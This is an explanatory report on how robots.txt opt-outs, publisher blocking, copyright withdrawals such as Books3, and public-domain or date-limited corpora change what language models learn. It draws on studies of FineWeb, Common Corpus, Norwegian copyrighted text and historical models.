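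$$\text{quality}=\sigma(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of published works on the topic, and $\sigma$ here is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The two variables explained about 60% of the variation in quality.

The largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which had about 1.2 million published works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which had 32. Giving ten references is hard when there are only 32 to draw on. Across all 24 topics, this model's scores had almost no correlation with the number of works, so the gap seems to have narrowed to the rarest subjects. The study is correlational and uses publication counts as a stand-in for training text, which the researchers could not inspect.

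### Missing, unoffered or second-hand

A model may answer a question wrongly even if it has stored the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to where the fact appeared and asking it to finish the sentence or answer a question. They then asked about the same fact without the article, in different wordings and in both directions. For example, they might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and also which band played its first gig at that club.

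GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could reason first. For Gemini 3 Pro, the difference between popular and obscure pages was 5 percentage points in storage but about 21 in recall. Reasoning first helped most with the obscure facts.

These results suggest that the model's own storage is less likely to be the bottleneck, at least for Wikipedia. But developers value Wikipedia as a source and other sites repeat much of its content, so its facts are among the least likely to disappear in filtering. The keeper's table of dates and deaths is a much harder case. If no copy reached the corpus, the model lacks those facts and can't produce them by reasoning or in response to a better question. Someone would have to add the table to the corpus or supply it in the prompt.

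A model may also learn a fact but leave it out of its answers by default. For example, it might answer a direct question about one disinfection method correctly but not mention that method when asked how to disinfect a coop. Suppose an idealised base model gives answers in the same proportions as its corpus. If a filter reduces the share of texts recommending the keeper's method from 5% to 2.6%, the model will suggest it about half as often. If the model instead always gives its most probable answer, it won't suggest the method before or after filtering. The user can still get the fact by asking for alternatives or naming the method, but only if they know there is something to ask for. Post-training can also change these defaults.

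Third, the model may learn about people only from outsiders' descriptions. Suppose a corpus has 600 posts by poultry keepers about an outbreak and 400 reports by officials and journalists. A filter that keeps 20% of the posts and 40% of the reports leaves 120 posts and 160 reports, so the keepers' share of the documents falls from 60% to 43%. If their forum opts out, their share falls to zero. The model could still learn when the outbreak began and how many birds the authorities culled. It would be less likely to learn why some keepers hid sick birds, or might give only the officials' explanation.

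The test by Calderon and colleagues could not detect this, because each of its questions has a single correct answer, and a model trained only on official reports might get every one right. A test that could detect it would have to compare the model's descriptions with what the keepers wrote about themselves. Adding more text on the subject may not fix the problem. If a developer adds another thousand official reports, the model may do better on dates and numbers while the keepers' own accounts become an even smaller share of the text on the subject.

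## Which websites withdraw their text from AI training

Since 2023, researchers have found that popular sites opt out of AI training more than obscure ones, news sites more than shops, and accurate news outlets far more than sites that spread falsehoods. These uneven rates upset the balance of a corpus more than equal rates would.

### What a robots.txt file does

A robots.txt file is a short text file at the top level of a website. The current standard, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, builds on a method that Koster devised in 1994. Each group of lines names one or more crawlers and lists the parts of the site they may or may not visit. The owner of a hobby forum might write:

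```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
```

GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI. The single slash stands for every page, so the first group is a request for GPTBot to stay off the whole site. The asterisk stands for every crawler without a group of its own. These crawlers, including Common Crawl's CCBot, may visit anything outside the members' area. The forum's posts would therefore still enter Common Crawl's archive, where OpenAI or anyone else could find them.

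Owners can only single out a crawler if they know its name. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined thousands of robots.txt files and found that 4.5% of websites had blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic did not recognise, but had not blocked its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. According to the standard, its rules "are not a form of access authorization", and a crawler that ignores them still gets the page unless the site's server refuses to send it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite two tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the rules. Other companies have a worse reputation. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, report that 26 news sites blocked the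 crawler of the AI search company Perplexity in July 2024, a month after press reports that it was ignoring robots.txt.

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) explains that EU copyright law lets anyone mine text they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. Courts still disagree about which forms of reservation count. A Dutch court, for instance, found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers.

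In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a new signal that websites can use to refuse AI training. An Anthropic employee wrote the proposal, which Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, compares with nearly two years of work on the subject at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the robots.txt standard. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that companies would still be free to ignore the signal, and that the four have pledged different timelines for honouring it.

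### Pages that crawlers have already collected

A robots.txt file affects only future visits. If a forum's owner blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, today, posts it collected in 2019 stay in Common Crawl's archive and in the corpora that developers have built from it. Common Crawl says it cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Common Crawl instead leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools.

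Developers who already hold the files therefore have to remove the pages themselves. To help them, Common Crawl (2025) keeps an opt-out registry of the legal requests it has received. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that one entry covers more than 900 news websites. Many publishers want Common Crawl itself to delete their pages. It agreed to remove articles from *The New York Times* and a group of Danish publishers, but *The Atlantic* reported in November 2025 that both sets were still available. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), rejected the magazine's accusation that the organization had lied to publishers. He has also said that nobody there ever described removal as instantaneous or complete.

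FineWeb is a widely used English corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and FineWeb-Edu is the part of it that a classifier rated as educational. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled addresses from FineWeb-Edu and found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that had barred Common Crawl from those same pages by August 2025.

Developers can apply a new opt-out to old crawls, as the Apertus team did, but robots.txt doesn't require them to. If they don't, their models will keep learning from articles a newspaper published before it opted out, but not from later ones.

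### How blocking spread

Longpre and colleagues traced the change through archived robots.txt files from January 2016 to April 2024. The files came from about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to the public corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They counted a domain's tokens as restricted if its file completely barred at least one of several AI developers or web archives.

By this measure, site owners had restricted about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora by mid-2023. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, and by April 2024 the restricted share was 5–7%. Among the domains that supplied the most text, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year. On news sites in this group, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

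These figures overstate what any one developer lost, because they count every site that blocked at least one crawler. In the sample of C4's largest domains, the sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens. The figure was 13.3% each for Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI training and 4.1% for Meta. Lesser-known developers were blocked less often, probably because many site owners had not heard of their crawlers or had not kept their block lists up to date.

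Websites also state their wishes in their terms of service, which are often much stricter. About 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use. Most crawlers ignore such terms, so these terms have affected corpora less than the percentage suggests.

In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected robots.txt files from the million sites that Chrome users visit most. They found that 10.6% blocked GPTBot completely, 9.5% blocked CCBot, 9.1% blocked ClaudeBot and 8.9% refused Google's AI training, while 4.0% blocked Google's ordinary search crawler. The rate for GPTBot was 25.2% among the thousand most popular sites. It exceeded 14% for entertainment and for news and politics, but was 9.0% for education and 4.0% for shopping.

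Money probably explains much of this pattern. Longpre and colleagues found paywalls on 24.6% of the domains that supplied the most text, compared with 1.6% of a random sample. A newspaper that sells its articles could lose sales if a chatbot can summarise them, whereas a shop usually wants as many people as possible to hear about its products.

Young software companies, like shops, rarely block AI training crawlers. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 start-ups in October 2026 and found that 18 (3.2%) blocked any AI training crawler. Most of the files did not mention AI crawlers. The researchers run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but they fixed their counting rules before collecting the data.

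### Which news outlets opt out

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared news outlets using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that judges the political leaning and accuracy of news sites. Of the 3,668 outlets they checked, 34.2% blocked GPTBot. The rate was 58.0% for neutral outlets, 19.6% for left-leaning ones and 4.1% for right-leaning ones. It was 55.4% for outlets rated high for factual reporting, 8.4% for those rated mixed and 3.7% for those rated low.

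Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used the same ratings to compare two more sharply separated groups. The reputable group had 3,369 outlets with high credibility and at most a slight political leaning. The misinformation group had 710 sites that the raters described as questionable, conspiratorial or pseudoscientific. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable group blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation group. Including working sites without the file, which were more common in the misinformation group, the rates were about 58% and 7%. The gap had been much smaller in September 2023, at 23% to 4.6%.

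Outside roughly the 10,000 most popular sites, reputable outlets blocked AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites of similar popularity. Reputable sites are more popular on average, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the difference in blocking.

The gap in actual access may be narrower, because a server can refuse a crawler that the site's robots.txt file allows. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for this by requesting each site's home page under the name ClaudeBot. Servers refused the request at 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites. Under the name "Anthropic-AI", the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. Hardly any of the misinformation sites that refused both names had also blocked them in robots.txt. A study that relies only on robots.txt files will therefore make misinformation sites look more open than they are.

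Both studies rely on the same organisation's ratings, so they do not independently confirm each other. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are somewhat subjective and mostly cover English-language outlets.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also classified sites by their audiences, without relying on raters. They used earlier research that matched Twitter accounts to US voter registrations and recorded which sites Democrats and Republicans shared. Among about 15,200 sites, 18.5% of those with a politically balanced audience blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one. By this measure, balanced sites still opt out more than partisan ones, but the large difference between left and right disappears. In September 2022, before OpenAI announced GPTBot, balanced and partisan sites blocked CCBot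 at almost the same rate.

### What full compliance would do to a corpus

The share formula shows how far these differences could tilt a corpus. In this example, a developer starts with equal thirds of neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning text and removes every site that blocks GPTBot. If blocking and non-blocking sites hold the same amount of text on average, each group's retention rate is the percentage of its sites that do not block. The table repeats the calculation for the groups based on audience.

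| Group | Sites that block GPTBot | Retention rate | Share of the corpus afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral outlets | 58.0% | 42.0% | 19.2% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 19.6% | 80.4% | 36.8% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 4.1% | 95.9% | 43.9% |
| Sites with a balanced audience | 18.5% | 81.5% | 30.5% |
| Sites with a Democratic audience | 7.3% | 92.7% | 34.7% |
| Sites with a Republican audience | 7.0% | 93.0% | 34.8% |

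With the outlet ratings, a corpus that starts as equal thirds becomes about 19% neutral, 37% left-leaning and 44% right-leaning. With the audience measure, it stays fairly close to equal thirds. The sites rated by audience also include many that are not news outlets, which may explain some of the difference, but the size of the tilt still depends heavily on which sites count as neutral.

Real corpora also differ from this calculation because they contain old text. If half the corpus came from crawls made before anyone blocked GPTBot, the shares by outlet rating would be about 27%, 35% and 38%. The tilt would grow as developers added newer crawls.

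A developer that respects a block on GPTBot can still use Common Crawl's copy of a site unless the owner has also blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. This loophole is closing among reputable news sites. In September 2023, 16.3% of them blocked GPTBot and only 4.8% blocked CCBot, but by May 2025 the figures were 52.5% and 48.3%. Many other sites still leave it open. Lawenda surveyed websites in five European countries and found that, among those that opted out by blocking AI crawlers, the share that had also blocked CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland.

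In 2025, *The Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times*, *Bild*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers while explicitly blocking others, a pattern Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. The same article can therefore be available to one company and missing from a rival's corpus. The developer that site owners block most often may have better access to some newspapers than competitors they block less. A publisher could also deliver its articles directly to a developer, which no survey of robots.txt files would detect.

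Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who work for the non-profits Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, complain in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (2026) that powerful technology firms are locking up data through exclusive agreements. Academic groups and small developers can rarely afford such deals, so corpora built only from openly crawlable text are the most likely to show the tilt in the table.

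### Changes in FineWeb

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for a skew in FineWeb by comparing a 2020 release with a 2025 release, each with more than 170 billion tokens.

| Source of the text | Share of tokens in 2020 | Share of tokens in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets with high factual reporting | 0.46% | 0.26% |
| Strongly partisan right | 19.3% | 24.8% |
| Strongly partisan left | 18.9% | 22.4% |
| Strongly partisan sites of either side, by audience | 27.7% | 31.0% |

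The changes are in the direction the blocking rates would predict, but their sizes are hard to interpret. Strongly partisan sites are very unlikely to have supplied over a third of all the text in FineWeb. The percentages for them are more likely shares of the text from sites with a known political leaning, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not say what total they used. They also report larger increases elsewhere in the paper, of 54.6% for the partisan left and 43.5% for the partisan right, when comparing text from before and after 2023.

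The researchers also do not claim that blocking caused the change. Their comparison begins more than three years before GPTBot appeared, and partisan sites may have published more, or Common Crawl may have visited them more often. A rough calculation suggests that blocking could explain much of the change. If partisan sites start with 27.7% of the text and every site that blocks GPTBot disappears, the partisan share rises to about 30.4%, close to the 31.0% the researchers found. This assumes that the 27.7% refers only to sites with a known audience, and that sites blocked CCBot, which collects FineWeb's text, at the same rates as GPTBot.

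The educational quality of FineWeb did not fall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored 10,000 passages from each release since 2015 on a scale of 0 to 5, using the classifier that was used to build FineWeb-Edu. Passages that scored at least 3 made up an average of 8.3% of tokens before 2022 and 9.7% since then. This is good evidence against a general decline in the quality of English web text. But the classifier does not check whether a passage is true or who published it, so a corpus could lose accurate reporting and keep its score if explanatory pages from other sites replaced the missing articles. Measuring the effect on trained models would require separate experiments.

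### Whose decision an opt-out records

Many website owners have never written a robots.txt file. The companies that host their sites or provide their shop software often write it for them. To find out how often this happens, Lawenda crawled 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. He compared each opt-out with these companies' templates. If a file matched no template, he checked whether other sites had an identical copy, and if none did, he treated it as an individual file.

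Across five countries, the share of websites that had opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs came from settings that a company had switched on by default. The figure was 71% in Slovakia and 15–20% in the other three countries.

Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. In August or September 2026, it apparently began adding a line to its customers' files that permits search but refuses AI training. In October, about 60% of its Czech shops had that line, and about 1% had a line permitting every use. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84%, close to Germany's.

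Website owners rarely change opt-out settings, whether they are on or off by default. Opt-outs that were on by default appeared on 60–95% of a company's sites, while those that owners had to switch on appeared on 2.1% at most. Only 0.19% of live sites on the website builder Squarespace used its option to block AI crawlers. Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent". A shopkeeper who keeps Shoptet's setting may agree with it or may never have seen it. Lawenda did not survey owners to find out. Owners of sites with no opt-out may likewise not know that they could refuse.

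Shoptet's line also differs from a crawler block in that it does not ask crawlers to stay away, so Common Crawl can still collect the shops' pages. It is then up to the developer to look for the line and leave the text out of the corpus.

Company defaults account for a smaller share of opt-outs in a more representative sample. Lawenda's lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which rarely records a site that blocks its crawler, so he also drew 10,000 domains at random from the official Slovak register. Of the working sites missing from Common Crawl's list, 4.78% had opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on it. He estimates that the list misses about a third of Slovak opt-outs. In the random sample, company defaults produced 30% of opt-outs rather than 71%, and individual files produced 47%. Not all individual files reflect personal decisions, because software appeared to have generated 43%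 of those Lawenda sampled from his main lists.

The law has not settled whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's decision. A site's owner often does not hold the rights to what others post there, so even an opt-out the owner chose may not come from the rights holder. Lawenda suggests that platforms could ask each new customer to choose, which would at least record the owner's explicit decision.

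## What models lose when copyrighted text is left out

Opt-outs and copyright claims remove text because of who owns it, regardless of its content. Researchers can measure what a model loses as a result through paired training, in which they train two otherwise identical models, one with the disputed text and one without, and compare their scores. Each comparison requires at least two full training runs, so the models tend to be small.

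### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues started with FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of the FineWeb corpus. They removed every document from sites whose robots.txt files, as of January 2025, disallowed crawlers on a list that included those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Common Crawl. The removed documents made up 8% of the tokens and included pages that Common Crawl had collected before their owners objected. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full corpus and the other using the reduced, or compliant, corpus.

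They call the resulting difference in test scores the data compliance gap. If $S$ is a model's score on some test, the gap can be written as

$$\text{gap}=S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{compliant}},$$

so a positive number means that respecting opt-outs made the model worse. The gap depends on the test, the model's size and the amount of training, so a corpus has no single gap. And because both models trained on 100 billion tokens, other web pages took the place of the missing ones. The experiment measures the effect of a different mixture of text rather than a smaller amount.

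On ten tests of general knowledge, common sense and language, the full model averaged 42.5 and the compliant model 42.8. The compliant model's lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande, in which the model picks which of two people or things completes a sentence, and guessing would score about 50. There is no obvious reason why removing opted-out sites would make a model better at this, so the difference is probably noise. On the other nine tests, the full model leads 41.4 to 41.1. The comparison includes only one model of each kind, so neither lead is strong evidence of a real difference.

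Fan and colleagues also tested what might happen if news publishers opted out en masse. They removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers from the compliant corpus, which cut its tokens by about another 4%, and trained a third model.

| Test | Full corpus | Without opted-out sites | Also without listed news sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| Winogrande | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
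| Average of the other nine | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

Fan and colleagues report an overall average of 42.6 for the third model, but its ten scores average 42.8. Removing the news sites also didn't hurt performance on questions about political claims or facts that change over time, which ought to depend on news more than most questions do.

Some of these tests could hardly have detected a loss. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers to each question, all three models scored between 20 and 21 percent, about what they would get by guessing.

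### Medicine, tables and false claims

The compliant model did noticeably worse on factual questions that draw on tables, lists and databases, and on those that use claims people have deliberately altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that mathematical, scientific and biomedical sites, which often opt out, publish many of the web's tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist falsehoods. They did not test either explanation separately.

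For medicine, they used a method that needed less compute. They took a compliant model late in its training and finished training it either on compliant text alone or with opted-out text from one field added back. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, adding medical sites raised the score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on public health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding news sites or mathematical and scientific sites produced no consistent gain in their own fields. In a shorter version, with 100 billion tokens in total, medical text raised the public health and science score by only 0.6 points, and the biomedical score fell by 0.4.

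Medicine may stand out partly because the researchers restored more medical text. The medical sites, such as WebMD and BioMed Central, held about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion for the news sites and 1.4 billion for the mathematical and scientific sites. A news collection ten times larger might also have had a visible effect.

### Copies on other sites

To see how far republished articles could make up for the missing sites, Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared a run of 50 consecutive words or tokens with a *New York Times* article. Such documents made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the compliant one, so about three quarters of the overlap remained despite the newspaper's opt-out. One of the remaining documents was a personal blog's copy of an article about a Google quantum computing laboratory. Blocked sites can also republish text that is available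 elsewhere. Medical Xpress, which blocks AI crawlers, had republished a Stanford University announcement about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome that also appeared on another site.

A developer can remove every page of a newspaper's site and still train on its articles if other sites have republished them. Republication therefore preserves knowledge, but it also means that following robots.txt may not do everything the publisher wanted.

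To look for knowledge that copies might not preserve, the researchers then had a model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about details in *New York Times* articles. The full model answered 28.9% correctly, the compliant model 27.5%, and the model without news sites 27.3%, when guessing would give 25%. The full model's lead over the compliant model is 14 questions out of 1,000, which could easily be chance, although Fan and colleagues count it as a loss of specific knowledge. After the longer training, adding opted-out news back at the end did not help either. The model scored 30.2% without it and 30.1% with it. The clearer benefit of compliance was that the model reproduced somewhat shorter passages of the newspaper word for word.

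The main doubt about these results is that the models were small. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, wrote the *New York Times* questions and could answer 91.7% of them without seeing the articles. The 1.5-billion-parameter models barely beat guessing, so they had little of this knowledge to lose. Gu and colleagues found that larger models learn rarer facts, so a large model trained without opted-out text could show a bigger gap, or a smaller one if it learned the same facts from fewer surviving copies. Fan and colleagues leave this question open. Their results describe the opt-outs of January 2025, which have since spread.

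### Books and newspapers in Norway

A language with fewer speakers has less other text on the web to replace what publishers withhold. In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian rights holders asked their government for compensation if developers used their works, and the culture ministry told the National Library to measure what those works contributed to language models. The library was well placed to do this because it had digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers.

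de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, describe the experiment. They assembled a base corpus of 40 billion words that left out books and newspapers under publishers' control, and an extended corpus of 82 billion words that included them. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each, for the same number of steps, so the base model went through its corpus about three times and the extended model about twice. Across 28 tasks, including translation, summarising and questions about Norwegian culture, the extended model scored 6.73% higher on average.

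To separate the contributions, they went back to the base model and trained it further on different parts of the copyrighted collection.

| Text added | Change from the base model's score |
|---|---|
| Everything, from the start of training | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
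| Fiction | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone account for nearly the whole gain, whereas removing news sites made no difference in English. The scarcity of Norwegian text and the choice of tests could both explain this difference, since several of the tests measure command of Norwegian rather than factual knowledge. Fiction lowered the average score but made the model's writing more varied. De la Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test creative writing or understanding of plot, where fiction might be expected to help.

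The experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the copyrighted text itself. The extended corpus was twice the size of the base corpus, and only 26 billion of the additional 42 billion words came from the publishers. Much of the rest was foreign-language text, added to keep the balance between languages. The models in the other rows also had 10,000 more training steps than the base model they were compared with. A fairer test would have given the base model the same amount of extra training on other good Norwegian text, though it might be hard to find enough.

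The advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, instead of from scratch. They suggest that Mistral had either already trained on so much text that a little more made no difference, or already trained on material like the Norwegian collection. Its developer has not disclosed its training data, so they could not tell which. Training the models to follow instructions also narrowed the gap.

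After seeing the results, some rights holders objected to the public release of models trained on newspapers included in the base corpus under an older agreement. The researchers removed about 1 billion words, one fortieth of the corpus, and trained new models, which performed as well as the old ones, even in Norwegian.

### The withdrawal of Books3

Copyright claims can also remove an entire collection. Books3 contained about 196,000 pirated books, including more than 30,000 titles from Penguin Random House. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, compiled it from a pirate library so that people outside the large companies could train on books like those he presumed the companies were using. It was online for nearly three years. Gizmodo reported that its host then removed it after a notice from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group.

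The books are still in shops and libraries, and a list of the titles survives, but the exact collection that earlier models trained on is no longer publicly available. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Common Corpus* that such withdrawals make earlier research impossible to repeat and often hurt independent developers and small research groups.

Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, used that list to estimate how much commercial models had learned from the collection. They chose 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. From each book they took up to 100 short passages that contained one name, hid the name, and asked six models to supply it. No model averaged above 17%, but people who try similar tests score zero.

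Comparing books inside and outside Books3 could mislead, because a book's popularity might affect both its chance of being pirated and how much people write about it on other websites. Jia and Nagaraj therefore relied on publication dates. Books3 has an unusually large number of books from the early 2010s, so a book's publication year helps predict whether it is included. If, after accounting for popularity, the year affects a model's score only through inclusion in Books3, a rise in scores for those years must come from Books3.

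By this method, a book's inclusion in Books3 raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 2.8 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 2.3. These models scored 11–12% on average, so the relative gains were 23% and 21%. The gains were 7–9% for Claude, Gemini and the larger of two Llama models, and the smaller Llama model showed no measurable effect. Scores rose more for less popular books, presumably because the models had fewer reviews, summaries and quotations to learn from instead.

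Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that the headline figure is an artefact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. He is right that filling in a character's name is a poor test of a model's general usefulness, but it is a reasonable test of whether the model has learned a particular book's contents. The assumption about dates is weaker, because other pirate libraries may contain many books from the same years. Most developers have not said whether they used Books3, so some of the effect could come from other copies.

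In a separate comparison in *Stacked from One* (2026), models were worse at predicting text when their later training omitted Books3. The paper attributes this to the books' clear structure and professional writing. If so, books may help a model handle long texts in general, as well as supplying facts about their contents.

### Models trained on permitted text

Some developers have moved beyond small experiments and built complete models under stricter rules. The Apertus team removed opted-out sites even from older crawls, but still had enough text to train on 15 trillion tokens, and its larger model has 70 billion parameters. Opt-outs on the scale of January 2025 therefore do not prevent developers from building a large model. But the team did not train an otherwise identical model with the removed text included, so Apertus's scores cannot be used to measure what the model lost. A comparison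 with another developer's model would mix the effect of opt-outs with differences in languages, filters, computing power and post-training.

Apertus excludes text whose owners have objected. A stricter rule is to include only text that is under an open licence or out of copyright. Langlais and colleagues describe Common Pile, an English collection of about 1 trillion tokens built this way. Its makers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, called Comma, and reported that they were competitive with the first two generations of Meta's Llama models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing and much unlicensed text. This is good evidence that such text can produce a useful model, but weaker evidence about what the missing text would have added, because the Llama models date from 2023 and also differ from Comma in other ways.

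Langlais and colleagues assembled Common Corpus, a larger dataset of about 2 trillion tokens in many languages. It combines government documents, scientific papers, code, openly licensed web pages, and old books and newspapers. Two small models trained on it performed about as well as others of their size.

Permitted text covers different material from the web, as well as less of it. Langlais and colleagues checked the thousand largest sites in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of the pages overlapped with Common Corpus. A developer who switches from web text to permitted text therefore loses most of the web's forums, shops and news sites, but gains court records, financial reports and library collections that few crawlers reach. Forum posts on bird flu, for example, would usually be missing, because their authors keep the copyright and seldom attach an open licence.

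### The age of public-domain text

Copyright lasts for decades, so most text whose copyright has expired is old. According to *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the supply of text available for training peaks between 1831 and 1930, because publishing habits and copyright law make English works from before 1931 especially easy to obtain. Most of the public-domain books and newspapers in Common Corpus come from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

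The skew varies by subject. Common Corpus includes financial documents from as recently as 2024, and its scientific papers come largely from the modern open-access movement, but its newspapers and literature are much older. A model trained on such a mixture might learn chemistry from recent papers and ideas about family life from Victorian novels, and its answers might give readers no sign that the sources differ in age.

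Old text can also be factually wrong. A poultry manual from 1900 might describe fowl plague well enough for a keeper to recognise it, but scientists did not identify the disease as a form of influenza until 1955. If the hobby forums have opted out and modern manuals are still in copyright, the old manual will supply a larger share of what the model learns about sick hens. Common Corpus records document dates, but these can reduce the problem only if developers include them in the training text or choose documents by age.

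Old prejudices are hard to filter out. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tested existing toxicity classifiers, trained on modern web text, on samples from Common Corpus. The classifiers gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to words such as "army" and "fear". One high-scoring passage, written like an old crime report, described a drunken man attacking his mother with a razor but did not recommend violence. Scanning errors make such classifiers even less accurate. Blocklists are no better. In one collection of old newspapers, the researchers found that "bitch" always referred to a female dog or other animal.

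Mistakes like these do more harm in a public-domain corpus because a developer has less text to replace what the filter removes. Arnett and colleagues therefore built their own classifier. They had Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, rate 2 million samples from 0 to 3 in each of five categories: violence, and prejudice about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. They then trained a smaller, faster model, Celadon, on about 640,000 of these ratings. A text with a total score of 3 or less passes unchanged unless it scores 3 in a single category. Among texts that don't pass, Llama adds a content warning to the milder ones and rewrites the worst in less offensive language.

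The evidence for the Celadon classifier is limited. People rated only 15 passages to guide the choice of model and instructions, and the researchers measured Celadon's accuracy against Llama's ratings, not people's. They did not train a language model to test whether the warnings or the rewriting helped.

A warning, like an archivist's note, leaves the original words in the training text, but rewriting a pamphlet distorts the historical record. Llama had instructions to preserve the style and tone, so a model trained on its rewrites could learn that people of the period wrote about minorities more politely than they did.

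### Models with no modern text

A growing number of researchers train models only on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, explains that some want a forecasting model whose training data cannot reveal the outcome. Others want to study history. Models trained this way show the age skew in its most extreme form because their training data includes no modern text.

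*A Language Model from 1913* compares several of them, including its own TypewriterLM, with models trained on modern text. One test consists of school science questions. In another, the models predict what happens next in an everyday situation such as cooking or fishing. The researchers also rewrote some of these situations in the English of about 1800, for example turning a modern kitchen into a hearth.

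| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | School science | Everyday situations | Similar situations in older English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

TypewriterLM, which was trained on old text, scored below GPT-2 XL in modern English despite having more than four times as many parameters, but it nearly caught up in older English. A test written in today's language therefore exaggerates how much a model loses by training on old text. Even in older English, however, Qwen3-4B stayed well ahead of TypewriterLM, partly because TypewriterLM had only 54 billion tokens of distinct text while Qwen3 models trained on trillions. The comparison cannot separate the effect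 of the text's age from the effect of its quantity.

Training on old text did not make the models reliable on the past either. When the researchers asked about notable events from before each model's cut-off date, the best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2% of them, and Talkie did so for 34.5%. Both had trained on text from the period, but histories written later probably explain many of these events more clearly and more often than documents from the time do.

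Keeping modern text out is also surprisingly difficult. TypewriterLM gave an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the researchers traced to a journal in their library collection. The catalogue listed the year the journal began, so volumes published decades later passed the date filter. Developers who select documents by date to correct an age skew would run into the same errors.

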